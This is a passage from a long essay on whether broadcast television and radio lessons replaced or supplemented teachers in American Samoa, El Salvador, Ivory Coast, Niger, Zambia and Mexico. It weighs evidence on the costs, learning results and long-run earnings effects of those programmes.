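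These remarks are anonymous, and they record hopes rather than actual payroll savings. In Trucano's own experience, teachers became more central after the technology arrived in every school system where he had worked, because using it well required more of them. He did not dispute the motive, though, and he thought technology could partly make up for the absence of teachers in places that had none.

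Unlike Trucano's anecdotes, the Mexican case includes a named official. Juan Carlos García Núñez, who ran the television schools, told The Christian Science Monitor that they were "the most efficient way to provide education", but conceded in the same article that "under any form of evaluation, telesecondaries come in last". The ministry was reviewing the schools to lower their costs and planned to expand them afterwards. Enrolment had already risen by 83% since 1995–96, against about 15% in other lower secondary schools. The government had justified the model by the remoteness of villages, but most of the new television schools were in and around the largest cities, where teachers were easier to find.

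Cost motivated some families as well as the government. One mother moved her son from an overcrowded vocational school to a television school with 12 pupils in the class, free books and none of the usual fees.

### Costs that the formulas leave out

If a donor covers the whole cost of a project, a supplement is free to the ministry while the grant lasts, which probably explains why so many pilots keep the teacher. But donors often pay for equipment and not for salaries, and equipment is the smaller part of the cost. In the World Bank's computer laboratories, the initial investment made up only 27 to 29% of the yearly cost, so even if a donor paid for all of it, the ministry would still pay more than $50 per pupil, over three times the limit for a primary pupil in Guatemala.

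When the grant ends, the ministry may drop the programme rather than use it to replace or supplement teachers. Trucano (2010), in *Interactive Radio Instruction*, asked whether radio lessons were "A Successful Permanent Pilot Project?", and the Global Partnership for Education's *Making (radio) waves* notes that many teachers go back to rote instruction once a radio programme ends. This is a serious objection to the prediction that scarcity leads to replacement, since a ministry too poor to supplement its teachers may also be too poor to run automated lessons in their place.

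The World Bank observed that some poor countries had cut school spending to little more than salaries and their schools still ran, whereas a technology project stops without money for maintenance, connections and training. A teacher can still teach something without chalk, but a classroom monitor without a working television has lost most of the lesson. In Mexico, a ministry study found 5,180 classrooms with no working television, according to The Christian Science Monitor. A ministry that saves on repairs as well as teachers ends up with little more than a monitor.

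Dismissing teachers also costs money. In the example above, replacement saves $2,000 a year per class. If the ministry has to give the departing teachers a year's pay, it needs three years to recover the money, and a strike or a lost election could do it more harm. Leaving a retiring teacher's post empty or opening a new school without specialists costs almost nothing, and villagers who never had a mathematics teacher have no union to oppose the decision. Governments are therefore more likely to replace future staff than present ones.

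The word "saving" is also misleading when a new school opens. *The Mexican Telesecundaria* (Mayo, McAnany and Klees, 1975) describes televised schooling for pupils who would otherwise have had none after sixth grade. The ministry had been spending nothing on these children's secondary education, so television raised the budget. It saved money only in comparison with the ordinary schools that the government would otherwise have had to build for them.

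The most important omission is the cost of mistakes, because the people who make the budget do not pay it. Pupils who learn less may earn less twenty years later, a loss that never appears in the education ministry's accounts. Carnoy and Levin warned that similar test scores could hide such differences, and noted that pupils in Mexico's ordinary schools more often wanted university training and professional careers. In a benefits office, a mistake can even look like a saving. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an officer costs $40 per claim and software costs $5, but the software wrongly refuses two more claims in every hundred, each worth $3,000. The office saves $35 per claim on administration and, on average, another $60 in benefits it should have paid. Claimants bear that loss, and many will never appeal. If the software overpaid instead, the loss would fall on the budget, and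 the office would have a strong reason to find and fix the fault.

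## Television in place of existing teachers: American Samoa, El Salvador and Ivory Coast

In American Samoa, El Salvador and Ivory Coast, governments brought television into classrooms that already had teachers. Televised lessons took over the explaining, the central part of a teacher's work, while the teachers stayed to prepare the class for each broadcast, keep order and run exercises afterwards. Many of these teachers had little training, so by the economists' reasoning a well-made studio lesson had a fair chance of being better than the teaching it replaced. Even so, by the early 1980s all three governments had abandoned the system or cut it back to almost nothing.

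### American Samoa

American Samoa is a small group of Pacific islands under United States rule, and Washington appointed its governor until 1978. Governor H. Rex Lee arrived in 1961 to find village schools in open-sided thatched houses and no teacher with a mainland teaching certificate. In a 1967 reading survey, the elementary teachers scored barely higher than their pupils. The main source here is *Bold Experiment* (1981), by the communications scholar Wilbur Schramm, Lyle Nelson and Mere Betham, which the educational technology blog Hack Education has summarised.

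Lee already believed in television, partly because his daughter had learned to type from a televised course and then found a job. Congress gave him $40,000 for a feasibility study, which the National Association of Educational Broadcasters carried out. In January 1962 the association recommended making television the main form of instruction. According to Hack Education, nobody seriously considered training the Samoan teachers better or replacing them with Americans. The Honolulu journalist John Griffin wrote in *Coming of Age Via ETV* (1968) that hiring Americans could have meant bringing in 300 or more, at great expense and with some loss of face for their Samoan colleagues. By that estimate, television took the place of perhaps 300 or more Americans whom the territory never hired.

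Broadcasting began on 4 October 1964, when only four of the 26 new schools were ready. In Time's *Growing Up in Samoa*, Lee said he wanted Samoan students to compete "on equal terms in mainland colleges". In September 1965 pupils in grades 7 and 8 spent ten minutes preparing for mathematics, watched a 20-minute lesson at eight o'clock and did 25 minutes of follow-up work with their own teacher before preparing for English. On a normal Wednesday they watched six broadcasts, totalling 115 minutes of a six-hour day. Officials told Griffin in 1968 that children watched for only about a quarter of the day, but the studio planned the rest of the day too, with exact directions for what the classroom teacher should do before, during and after each lesson. After the pupils left, the teachers had a training session with its own broadcast.

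The studio teachers each made 10 to 15 programmes a week and struggled to keep up. Worksheets often reached the classroom long after the lesson. Most of the studio teachers came from the US mainland and taught in English after third grade, but most pupils spoke Samoan at home. A science teacher could therefore use only words that the English course had already covered. When a class needed more time on a topic, the local teacher could not delay the next broadcast.

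President Lyndon Johnson stopped in American Samoa in October 1966 and said that Samoan children were "learning twice as fast as they once did". Nobody could have known that, because nobody had systematically collected comparable test scores from before television lessons began. When Schramm and his co-authors looked for such scores years later, they found partial results from 1932, 1935 and 1950 and some copied figures from 1962 to 1964. They concluded that this evidence could not show whether television had succeeded or failed, only that it "did not accomplish the expected miracle".

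In the first systematic survey of pupils, in 1972, 70.6% of fifth-graders but only 23.5% of twelfth-graders said they learned better with television. In 1968 Griffin had noticed that sound carried between classrooms, and officials had blamed the trouble in the high schools on the older pupils' poor early schooling. That explanation is weak for the 1972 results, because that year's twelfth-graders had been in fourth or fifth grade when the broadcasts began.

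Lee left in 1967. His successor, Owen Aspinall, had little enthusiasm for the project and told Griffin that giving up vocational education had been "a drastic mistake". In 1973 policymakers let teachers decide whether to use a broadcast at all. By 1975 the high schools had stopped using the broadcasts, and by 1979 the studio, which had once made 6,000 programmes a year, was making a single series. Teachers now used television when it suited them, which is close to what Cuban and Reich would predict. But this took nine years and an official decision, because the timetable had previously given teachers no choice.

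For *A Study Of The Attitudes Of Public School Teachers Toward Instructional Television*, Faleali'i (1976) sent questionnaires to 350 teachers in American Samoa and got 240 usable replies. The replies suggest that teachers generally accepted television and did not see it as a threat to their jobs. It was established in elementary schools but not in secondary schools. By then, however, teachers had controlled how television was used for about three years, so the replies are weak evidence of how they felt when the studio controlled their school day.

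### El Salvador

Johnson, an enthusiast for school television, discussed it with Colonel Fidel Sánchez Hernández, the president-elect of El Salvador, at a summit in Uruguay in April 1967. Salvadoran officials already favored the idea. Walter Béneke, the ambassador to Japan, admired that country's educational broadcasts and had been urging the education ministry to adopt school television since 1961. In 1964 the national planning office had written to the World Bank that small schools could use "a monitor instead of a teacher".

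Béneke became education minister, and in 1968 the government launched an eleven-part reform. The ministry introduced television for grades 7 to 9, retrained teachers, rewrote the curriculum, issued new guides and workbooks, told school inspectors to advise rather than inspect, and changed the rules for grading and promotion. It also reorganised itself, added technical courses in grades 10 to 12, built classrooms, abolished fees in grades 7 to 9, and put schools on double sessions with shorter hours.

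Broadcasts began in February 1969 with about 1,000 seventh-graders. A teacher in the studio taught for 20 minutes, and the classroom teacher then cleared up difficult points and answered questions. By 1972 the system reached 1,179 classes in 263 schools, according to Schramm, in *Instructional television in the educational reform of El Salvador*. (Schramm dates the pilot to 1970, which was in fact the year when television spread to more than half of the country's public seventh-graders.)

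No teacher lost a job to television, but each had to teach more pupils. Enrolment rose by 35% after the ministry abolished fees, and there were too few classrooms, so teachers gave each day's lessons twice, to a morning group and an afternoon group, for a nominal rise in pay. Three of Schramm's doctoral students wrote in a UNESCO journal that the ministry had offset some of the cost of television by increasing teachers' hours and class sizes. In effect, it avoided hiring extra teachers. It is hard to say how much of this saving to credit to television, since a ministry can impose a second shift without it.

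The US aid agency paid for an evaluation by a Stanford University team led by Schramm. He was hardly neutral, because his favourable reports on American Samoa had helped to persuade Johnson in the first place. The researchers divided pupils into experimental and control groups, gave them a series of tests and concluded that pupils learned more under the new system than under the old one. Schramm also reported that learning gains had become more equal.

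The effect of television is hard to isolate because it arrived with ten other changes. A pupil with a set in the classroom usually also had a retrained teacher, a new syllabus and a new workbook, and any of these can raise a test score. To separate them, one would have to compare those pupils with others who had everything except the set. Other parts of the reform probably lowered scores. Shorter hours reduced teaching time, and free places must have brought in some children whose parents could not have paid before, so a comparison with earlier years may understate what the new lessons achieved. The package as a whole seems to have raised scores, but nobody has shown how much of the gain came from television.

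### The teachers' strikes

The Salvadoran teachers' union, ANDES, won legal recognition in 1967 and held its first mass strike in 1968, over benefits. The television broadcasts had not started, so they cannot have been the main cause. The Stanford team's surveys suggest that teachers were open to the reform at first. Their resentment grew as they lived with it. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, teachers striking in 1971 objected to promoting every pupil to the next grade and to a new mathematics curriculum they considered pointless. They also complained that most of the new money was going to equipment. Arnoldo Vaquerano, one of the union's founders, later said that the government wanted to stop producing new teachers and manage with "two or three teachers for several grades".

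The 1971 teachers' strike in El Salvador was an accidental test of whether television could replace teachers, and the broadcasts alone could not keep the schools open. The lessons went out as usual, which gave the impression that the government believed television could do a teacher's job. But only five of the 45 schools that the Stanford team was monitoring ran normally. In the others, perhaps 15 to 25% of classes took place, some of them with substitutes and few pupils. High school students' associations supported the strike, so a boycott may explain some of the empty seats.

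Both strikes ended with some concessions. The government treated the strikers as communists, and after 1968 it dismissed activists or transferred them to distant towns. Its forces killed two workers who had supported the 1968 strike, and a member of the union was murdered in August 1971. Many teachers who had begun with moderate demands joined the militant left later in the decade.

El Salvador's education ministry slowly abandoned school television in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The signal covered only about 60% of the country, it was not unusual for half the sets in a school to be out of order, and the operating cost per pupil had risen by at least 13%. In the civil war that followed, guerrillas bombed the transmission towers and the army turned the national teacher-training college into a garrison.

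### Niger's pilot and the Ivorian plan

Other governments took these projects as models before anyone had good evidence about them. In 1969 the Ivorian education ministry and UNESCO published the findings of missions to Niger, El Salvador and American Samoa in *Education by Television*. American Samoa had no usable baseline, and El Salvador began broadcasting only that year.

Niger had the most encouraging results. Its French-funded pilot ran from 1964 to 1979 and, unlike the other projects, had no existing teachers to displace, because it served village children who had no school. Monitors with a primary-school certificate and two months' training staffed the classes. Alzouma (2012), in *Technologies éducatives et développement*, found that evaluators almost unanimously judged the pupils to be ahead of those in ordinary schools, especially in French. Of 30 former pupils Alzouma interviewed,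 23 called the experience positive. One retired monitor remembered at least 25 of every 30 candidates passing the primary leaving examination.

Alzouma warns that these witnesses had close ties to the system, and suspects that the visiting experts had an interest in winning more projects like it. The pilot also had unusually generous support, employing 135 people, 55 of them French, to provide broadcasts for 214 classes. Still, the pilot is the best evidence from these four countries that a broadcast and a barely trained adult can teach children well.

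Ivory Coast tried to do this nationwide, with a programme that began in 1971 and aimed to bring every child into primary school within fifteen years. Prosperetti's *Between Education and Catastrophe* (2019) calls the programme a paradox, because Ivory Coast was otherwise very conservative about education, and explains it by the importance of schooling in the state's development plans. The backers included UNICEF, the World Bank, the Ford Foundation and eight foreign governments. One forecast was that the programme would add 7 to 8% to the national budget and raise the returns on education spending by 40 to 50%.

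Unlike the pilot in Niger, the Ivorian programme had to win over existing teachers. The newspaper Fraternité Matin told them in September 1971 that the teacher was becoming "more and more important", and presented television as a permanent training college for them. By the mid-1970s the production centre in Bouaké had more than 500 designers and technicians, and about 30% of classes in several primary grades received the broadcasts, according to ICEM-Freinet, a French teachers' movement.

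The evidence on learning in Ivory Coast is thin and mixed. In 1976, when television reached the last grade of primary school, 55% of pupils failed the secondary school entrance examination. A French diplomatic note said that television had complicated matters, but high failure rates were nothing new. By one disputed estimate, 20 to 40% of broadcasts never reached the classroom. Désalmand, cited by Alzouma, studied the programme, found the pupils spontaneous, curious and critical, and thought that a conservative society turned against television for that reason.

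In August 1980 the newspaper Fraternité Matin invited readers to debate the programme, and about 300 critics wrote in. A university professor called for an end to the "waste", and another contributor asked whether the system was producing eloquent children or mere parrots. The primary-school inspectors defended the programme. It closed in 1982.

### Why the broadcasts stopped

Poor learning results do little to explain why these television projects ended or declined. Niger closed its project, which had the best reputation for learning, and El Salvador let its system decay after a favourable evaluation. In American Samoa, nobody had the data to judge the results. Complaints about learning played a visible part only in Ivory Coast, where critics also complained about waste.

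Resistance by teachers is a better explanation, but strikes alone did not stop the broadcasts. Organised opposition was strongest in El Salvador, yet the number of television classes there grew more than fourfold between 1970 and 1972, despite a major strike in that period. Samoan teachers do not seem to have resisted as strongly, and television use declined earlier there. Even where a strike failed, teachers could still undermine the lessons quietly. In 1976 a doctoral student watched a Salvadoran teacher switch on the set five minutes late and then sit writing in a notebook while pupils carried in benches and swept the floor.

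Cost was probably the main problem in Niger. The pilot's planners had estimated that television teaching would break even at 170,000 pupils, but 214 classes of about 50 held fewer than 11,000. In its early years the pilot had cost $1,156 per pupil, because only about 800 children shared the whole cost of a studio. Reaching the rest of the country would have taken relay stations or a satellite, which Niger could not afford. The savings on staff were also uncertain. Young people with secondary-school certificates could not find work and asked why the government was employing monitors with less education than they had. Hiring them instead would have meant paying more. Mexico's television teachers had similarly pushed up their own pay by striking.

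Foreign money also mattered, since France paid more than three-quarters of the recurrent costs it shared with Niger. But the end of outside funding cannot explain why broadcasts shrank in American Samoa, where Congress kept paying and spending per pupil rose from $50 in 1961 to $1,041 in 1980.

The timing often fits a change of government better than a change in the evidence. American Samoa began to lose interest when Lee left, and its education department lost the station in 1976, when the most popular programmes on the islands were *Police Woman* and *Sanford and Son*. In Niger, Colonel Seyni Kountché overthrew President Diori Hamani in 1974 and later turned the school channel into a national station that carried the regime's propaganda. In El Salvador, government political communication officers took over the station during the civil war.

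Few teachers had a reason to defend the broadcasts, because television had reduced their authority. Before 1964 most Samoan schools answered to their own village, but afterwards a studio on the main island set the daily schedule for all of them. In El Salvador only 20% of teachers had appropriate training for the level they taught, and the teacher on the screen made this obvious to the class. A former pupil recalled that the studio teacher "was never wrong", so the local teacher was to blame for whatever the class failed to understand. The Stanford researchers noted with approval that the classroom teacher's word was "no longer the only word".

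Experienced educators in the Salvadoran ministry also gradually lost influence, often to economic planners and businessmen. Some had once taught and might have warned that a village teacher would feel humiliated. When the planning office asked the World Bank for help with television in 1964, the education minister knew nothing about it until a UNESCO representative came to ask for details.

Teachers in France were better placed to refuse school television. Officials there also hoped it would make up for a shortage of qualified teachers, and unions objected that teaching was too complex to hand to a machine. France ended up letting each teacher decide whether to use it, while its aid ministry paid for a system in Niger built around television. This fits Eubanks's argument that governments try automated systems first on people who have little power to object. D. de Saivre, a French official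 of the period, remembered feeling that the aid programme treated African countries as "gigantic laboratories" for projects that nobody could try in France.

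## Broadcast lessons where there were no teachers: radio centres and Mexico's television schools

Like Niger's television pilot, radio programmes in other African countries have reached children who had no school, but with far less equipment. Mexico has built thousands of television schools for such children, and they are still open. If the economists are right that machines help most where the alternative is worst, these programmes should have helped children a lot.

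### How an interactive radio lesson works

A Stanford University team devised interactive radio instruction for mathematics lessons in Nicaragua in the early 1970s, according to Bosch, Rhodes and Kariuki (2002) in *Interactive Radio Instruction: An Update from the Field*. The method depends on scripted pauses because the presenter cannot hear when the class has answered. The Nicaraguan lessons took about 20 minutes on air and 20 afterwards. The lesson below is invented but follows that pattern.

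| Minutes | On the radio | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | A counting song | Pupils sing while the adult hands out bottle tops |
| 2–7 | The presenter asks for three plus two, pauses for four seconds, gives the answer and goes on to the next sum | Pupils call out each answer together |
| 7–12 | In a story, a girl buys mangoes and needs to work out her change; the sound stops before she does | Pupils find the answer with the bottle tops |
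| 12–16 | The presenter asks the adult to send a pupil to the board, then plays music for half a minute | One pupil writes the sum and the others check it |
| 16–20 | The presenter reads out five sums, with a pause after each | Pupils write the answers on worksheets |
| 20–40 | Nothing | The adult leads more practice from a printed guide |

Every pupil hears the right answer seconds after answering, which a teacher with 60 children can seldom manage. But only the adult in the room can notice whether the class has understood. The broadcast pauses for the same length of time either way, and it goes on to the next sum even if half the pupils called out the wrong number.

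The adult therefore matters a good deal, even with a script. Damani and Mitchell (2020), in *Rapid Evidence Review*, reviewed 66 papers on educational radio and found that its benefits are greatest when a teacher leads the activities. Without the activities and someone trained to run them, the radio only replaces a lecturing teacher. They found little evidence on children who listen alone at home. Broadcasts may also train the adult by demonstrating a better way of teaching every day, and a programme in Guinea seems to have helped its teachers in this way. But Damani and Mitchell did not think the evidence showed that teachers changed how they taught outside the broadcasts.

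### The Nicaraguan experiment and weaker studies since

The strongest early test also came from Nicaragua. In an experiment published in 1981, Jamison, Searle, Galda and Heyneman compared primary classes given radio mathematics lessons with classes given textbooks and classes given neither. The textbook classes are a useful comparison because a ministry with a little money to spend could buy books instead of radio lessons. *Radio delivers education at a low cost to hard-to-reach population*, a post on UNESCO's World Education Blog, reports that the radio pupils soon matched and then passed children at nearby schools in mathematics, although many of them were not fluent in Spanish.

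The post describes these pupils as children whose farm work kept them from finishing school. But the lessons Searle and colleagues described went to ordinary classes, where a teacher led the second half. The best-designed radio study therefore seems to have tested radio as a supplement to a teacher. The studies of radio as a replacement for teachers are weaker.

The Education Development Center, an American non-profit that has run radio projects in more than 50 countries, pooled test results from 13 of them, from Nicaragua in 1977 to Indonesia in 2008. Damani and Mitchell report that the effects were largest in English, followed by literacy in local languages, mathematics and social studies. Younger children generally gained more than older ones, and fourth-graders gained reliably in languages but less so in mathematics. The order of subjects probably depends partly on what children would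 have learned without radio, since most village teachers can add but many speak little English. The lack of pictures may also matter, and Damani and Mitchell suggest it is a greater handicap in advanced mathematics.

The organisation was reviewing its own projects, which is a reason for some caution. World Education Blog cites studies from at least 25 countries in which pupils' results rose with their exposure to radio lessons, but these studies have a more general weakness. A school that plays every broadcast probably also has fresh batteries, a punctual teacher and pupils who turn up, so it would tend to do better than other schools even without the radio lessons.

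Zambia put radio where there was no teacher. Its government first tried the lessons in community centres for children who were out of school, including orphans whose parents had died of AIDS. Local mentors ran the centres. The programme, *Learning at Taonga Market*, reached 3,000 centres and 1.2 million pupils over ten years, and the UNESCO post says that these pupils consistently outperformed those in government schools. (The post gives exactly the same two figures for a radio programme in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so one pair may be a copying error.)

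It would be remarkable if mentors with a radio outperformed government schools, but the post gives no details of the comparison, which could mislead in several ways. Orphans who started school late may have been older than government pupils in the same grade, and older children usually find first-grade work easier. The weakest pupils may have left the centres before the test. Government classes may also have been so crowded that they were easy to outperform. A fair test would use a lottery to decide which of the villages that wanted a centre got one, then test every child in all of them, including those who never attended. It would also show how much more children learned by having a centre, which is more useful to know because the alternative for most of them was no lessons at all. On that comparison, the centres could be well worth having even if they taught less than a government school.

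### Radio after the grant

Donors have paid for much educational radio. Damani and Mitchell list the American, British and Japanese aid agencies, the Inter-American Development Bank and the UN among its supporters, and conclude that a programme's survival depends on successive governments staying committed to it. By 2002, according to Bosch and colleagues, 20 countries had developed such programmes, and many had lasted for up to ten years. That is a long time for an aid project but a short one for a school system. Guinea's programme had the widest reach, with 880,000 pupils in almost all the country's primary schools.

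The end of a radio programme can do more harm in a centre with no teacher than in an ordinary school. The school still has the teacher who led the radio activities, although the Global Partnership for Education has noted that many go back to rote instruction. A centre's mentor may not know enough mathematics to continue the lessons. Families cannot easily fill the gap, because only a quarter of the poorest fifth of households in 24 low- and lower-middle-income countries owned a radio in 2018–21, according to World Education Blog.

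Nigeria's radio programme for nomadic herders has lasted longer than most. A government commission planned it in 1996, after finding that herders carried radios with them. It now has its own station, which broadcasts in four languages. It has struggled with small budgets and untrained teachers, but it belongs to a permanent public body rather than a project with an end date.

### How Mexico built its television schools

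In Mexico, the government ran the programme from the start. The television schools began with a trial in September 1966, in which 83 pupils watched live lessons on closed-circuit television. Three groups had a teacher in the room and a fourth worked independently. About 76% met the course's goals, close to the rate in ordinary classes, according to *La telesecundaria en México* (Navarrete-Cazales and López-Hernández, 2022). In January 1968 the government made television schools part of the national system.

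A 1967 circular, translated by Fabregas and Navarro-Sola, required each community to set up a board and provide a clean room, a television set, furniture, a small library and curtains to darken the room during broadcasts. The ministry would then see whether it could send a monitor. In 1968, 650 communities applied and the ministry approved 304.

The big expansion came later, when the federal government reached agreements with the states, and the number of television schools rose from 694 to 3,279 in 1981 alone. In 1993 lower secondary education became compulsory, so the government had to offer places everywhere, and television schools were the cheapest way to do it. By 2016 they made up 48% of the country's lower secondary schools but had 21% of the pupils, or 1.4 million, because the average television school has 76 pupils and a standard school has about 400.

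The 15-minute broadcast and the 35 minutes of classwork that follow it are the same in every village. The timetable staggers the grades, so one grade's lesson starts as another's finishes. The producers choose teachers who are good at explaining things as presenters, and each lesson takes about 20 days and costs $30,000 to $50,000 to make, according to Borghesan and Vasey (2024), in *The Marginal Returns to Distance Education*. If 300,000 pupils watch a lesson, the first showing costs 10 to 17 cents per pupil and a repeat costs almost nothing.

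Mexico kept nearly everything else about a school. Pupils go to a building every day, with classmates and a monitor who knows them and marks their work. They follow the same core curriculum as pupils elsewhere and earn a certificate that upper secondary schools accept on equal terms. One monitor replaces the six to eight teachers a standard class would have, but staff pay is still about a third of the cost per pupil. In American Samoa and El Salvador, the studio lesson came between existing teachers and their classes, whereas in Mexican villages it brought subjects that the monitor could not have taught alone.

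### Graduation and earnings, twenty years on

Fabregas and Navarro-Sola compared adults of different ages, using the fact that the schools opened at different times in different places. Pupils normally start lower secondary school at 12, so people who were already 16 when a school opened in their area had almost certainly missed it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a municipality gains several television schools. Among people too old to attend them, 40% had finished lower secondary school, against 60% of those young enough. Graduation was rising across Mexico, so the schools don't account for all 20 points. If it rose from 55% to 67% over the same years in a municipality with few television schools, about 12 of the 20 points would probably have come anyway, and the schools added the other 8. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

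Fabregas and Navarro-Sola used 2010 census data to compare 2,325 municipalities, about half of which had crossed a threshold for having many television schools per child. In the municipalities with many schools, people who had been young enough to attend them were 8 percentage points more likely to have finished lower secondary school, from an average of 63%. They had 0.4 more years of schooling and earned 8% more per hour. They were also slightly more likely to have a job, and their monthly income was about 365 pesos ($30) higher. These averages include many people who never went to a television school, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

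The gains came mainly from children who would otherwise have stopped at primary school. Enrolment records from the 1990s suggest that, ten years after a municipality gained many television schools, about two-thirds of the children affected would not have been in school without them, and up to a third might have come from standard schools, though these estimates are imprecise. Television schools drew hardly any pupils away from standard schools in farming areas, where standard schools were rare, but there are signs that they did draw pupils away in more developed areas.

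Farming areas and developed areas gained about the same amount of schooling, but monthly income rose by 121 pesos in places with few service jobs and by 403 in places with more of them. This is presumably because a certificate is worth more where employers are hiring. People with access to the television schools were no more likely to finish upper secondary school, and many villages had no upper secondary school nearby.

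The census does not record where people lived as teenagers, so Fabregas and Navarro-Sola had to use where people lived in 2010. The schools' effect would look too small if ambitious former pupils had moved to the city, because their success would count towards the city's average, and too large if ambitious families had moved to places with schools. A 2016 survey that asked people where they lived at 14 gave a similar result for graduation and showed only a small, uncertain effect of the schools on moving away, which is fairly reassuring.

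A harder problem is that primary school graduation was already rising faster in places that later gained many television schools, probably because officials built them where more children were ready to attend. To deal with this, Fabregas and Navarro-Sola allowed each municipality its own trend. They also looked separately at the 145 municipalities that gained many schools just after the 1993 law, when the timing depended more on the law than on local demand. The education effects were similar there, though the earnings estimates were noisier.

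### Television school or standard school

Whether television schools teach less than standard schools matters to children who have a standard school nearby. Test scores alone cannot settle this, because television schools take poorer pupils who start further behind. Among pupils who moved up to secondary school in 2008, those bound for television schools were 47 points behind in mathematics on a national test with a standard deviation of about 100. A year later they were 7 points behind, and by ninth grade they were 28 points ahead. The gain may reflect good teaching, but it may also reflect differences between the pupils that the test did not measure.

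Borghesan and Vasey used distance to separate the school's effect from differences between pupils. Families tend to choose the nearer school, but living nearer to a television school doesn't itself make a child better at algebra. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two groups of pupils have the same sixth-grade scores and similar families. The first group lives nearer to the television school, and 60% attend it. The second lives nearer to the standard school, and only 20% attend the television school. If the first group scores 10 points higher a year later, the extra 40% who went to television schools must account for the difference, so they gained an average of 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 points.

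The real calculation covered 122,689 pupils and accounted for their sixth-grade scores, family income, mother's education and several other factors. For each kilometre that the television school was closer, relative to the standard school, pupils were about 3.4 percentage points more likely to attend it. The simple method in the example gave a gain of 25 points in mathematics, but that figure mostly reflects pupils whose choice depends on distance. Borghesan and Vasey therefore estimated the gain separately for pupils with different degrees of reluctance to attend, then averaged across all pupils.

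After one year, the average pupil would score 0.364 SD higher in mathematics and 0.230 SD higher in Spanish at a television school than at a standard one. In mathematics, that would move a pupil from the 50th to about the 64th percentile. These averages include pupils who would almost never choose a television school, and the estimates for the most reluctant pupils are the largest and least certain. The gains for pupils who attend television schools, 0.273 SD in mathematics and 0.173 SD in Spanish, are better for judging the schools as they are. Pupils who enter with average scores gain the most, perhaps because lessons taught at one pace nationwide suit them best.

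The method would give wrong results if distance affected scores in some other way, for example if pupils with a long walk arrived tired. Borghesan and Vasey repeated the analysis with the distance each pupil actually travelled and got almost the same results. But they left out pupils without both kinds of school within 15 kilometres, which excludes some of the most remote villages. They also left out the states of Guerrero, Michoacán and Oaxaca, where test data were limited because the teachers' unions opposed the tests. The study therefore covers places where pupils had a choice of school, and provides little evidence about the villages that the television schools were originally for.

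Surprisingly, one generalist with a television did better than a team of specialists, perhaps because some standard schools worked so badly. Only 56% of secondary heads said that teacher absence was rarely or never a problem, and heads of standard schools complained of it much more than heads of television schools. When a standard school's mathematics teacher is absent, often nobody teaches the lesson. The broadcasts also cover the whole year's syllabus on time, so television pupils may have been taught more of what was on the test. Borghesan and Vasey warn against crediting the broadcasts alone, since television schools also provide workbooks, reference books and the monitor.

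### Benefits, costs and the choice of interest rate

Fabregas and Navarro-Sola also asked whether the schools were worth the money. They took an income gain of 468 pesos a month, or 5,616 a year, from having one more television school for every 50 children. They assumed that it would last for 45 working years and start three years late, and that money a year from now is worth 2% less than money today. That gives a value today of

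5,616 × (1 − 1.02^−45) / 0.02 ÷ 1.02^3 ≈ 156,000 pesos

or about $12,350 per person. Summed over everyone affected, the benefit comes to 143.2 billion pesos. The costs come to 42.2 billion, including the wages that pupils gave up by staying in school and an allowance for the harm that taxes do to the economy. The benefits are about 3.4 times the costs.

Most of the benefits arrive decades after the costs, so the result depends heavily on the 2% discount rate. At 5%, with the same costs, the ratio falls to about 1.9. At 10%, the rate built into the cost figures for school buildings and equipment, it is about 0.9 and the schools no longer pay for themselves. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola regard 3.4 as a minimum, however, because they assumed that wages would never grow and counted only earnings as benefits.

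They put the ratio for standard schools at about 1.5, but only by assuming that these schools would raise earnings as much as television schools. Their estimates of each kind of school's effects where the government actually built it look rather different.

| Effect of one more school per 50 children | Television school | Standard school |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing lower secondary school | +13 points | +11 points |
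| Years of schooling | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Monthly income | +468 pesos | +1,046 pesos |
| Monthly income per extra year of schooling | +1,141 pesos | +864 pesos |

A standard school raised monthly income by 2.2 times as much as a television school. With that gain, its benefit-cost ratio would be about 3.3, almost the same as the television school's. The comparison favours standard schools, because they were usually in richer places with more jobs and with upper secondary schools nearby. Six specialist teachers in a mountain village would probably have achieved less. Still, the claim that television schools are a far better investment depends on an assumption about how standard schools would have performed in villages that never had them.

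The two studies also cover different periods of pupils' lives. Television pupils learned more in their first year, while standard schools led to three times as many extra years of education as television schools did. A ministry that judged the schools by test scores alone would miss what happened to pupils after they left.

### Monitors without training and schools without a good name

Mexicans have generally thought poorly of television schools. Borghesan and Vasey suggest that this may be why the pupils least likely to attend would gain the most, since parents who believed the schools were bad kept their children away. Another explanation they offer is that families may care more about keeping their children in school than about test scores. Pupils who do attend become 7 percentage points more likely to be in school in ninth grade.

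The bad reputation has some basis. In the most recent national assessment that Navarrete-Cazales and López-Hernández cite, from 2017, television schools came last in both language and mathematics. Part of the reason is that 75% of their pupils lived in areas of high or very high deprivation, compared with less than 30% in standard schools. This result is harder to reconcile with television pupils' lead in ninth-grade mathematics a few years earlier, though the tests and the pupils were different.

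Monitors also went without proper training for decades. In the early 1970s, a Stanford evaluation found that most of them had trained as primary school teachers and that only 44% of pupils finished. The ministry opened a degree for monitors in 1975, but few were interested and it closed two years later. A new one did not start until 2001. That year, Santos and Carvajal concluded that rural television schools deepened their pupils' disadvantages by giving the worst service to those who needed the most help, a complaint similar to Eubanks's. Their conclusion is compatible with the long-run results, because a television school can be much worse than a school in town and still much better than no school.

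Since a reform in 2006, Mexico's television schools have kept their monitors but relied less on television. The daily timetable no longer has to follow the broadcasts, and monitors can choose books, videos and digital materials to suit the class. It is hard to know how much this had changed classrooms by 2008–09, when the pupils in Borghesan and Vasey's study took their first secondary school tests. Borghesan and Vasey still list the fixed broadcast schedule among the likely reasons for the pupils' gains.

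### Whether Mexico put off hiring subject teachers

The children who went to television schools were mostly better off for it. Their villages could still have lost out if the schools gave the government a reason never to send subject teachers.

The planning rules make this plausible. From 1986, officials mapped the area each school served, 5 kilometres along a paved road for a television school and 7 for a standard one, and looked for communities outside these areas. A village with a television school would presumably no longer have counted as unserved. From 1993, the law required the government to offer every child a place. Without a cheap way to do this, the government might have had to hire more specialists, or it might have ignored the law in the most remote places, as governments often do.

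Fabregas and Navarro-Sola found no sudden change in the number of standard schools when a municipality gained many television schools. They were checking whether new standard schools explained their results, not whether the government would otherwise have built more of them. Enrolment in standard schools fell gradually afterwards, but by too little to rule out chance.

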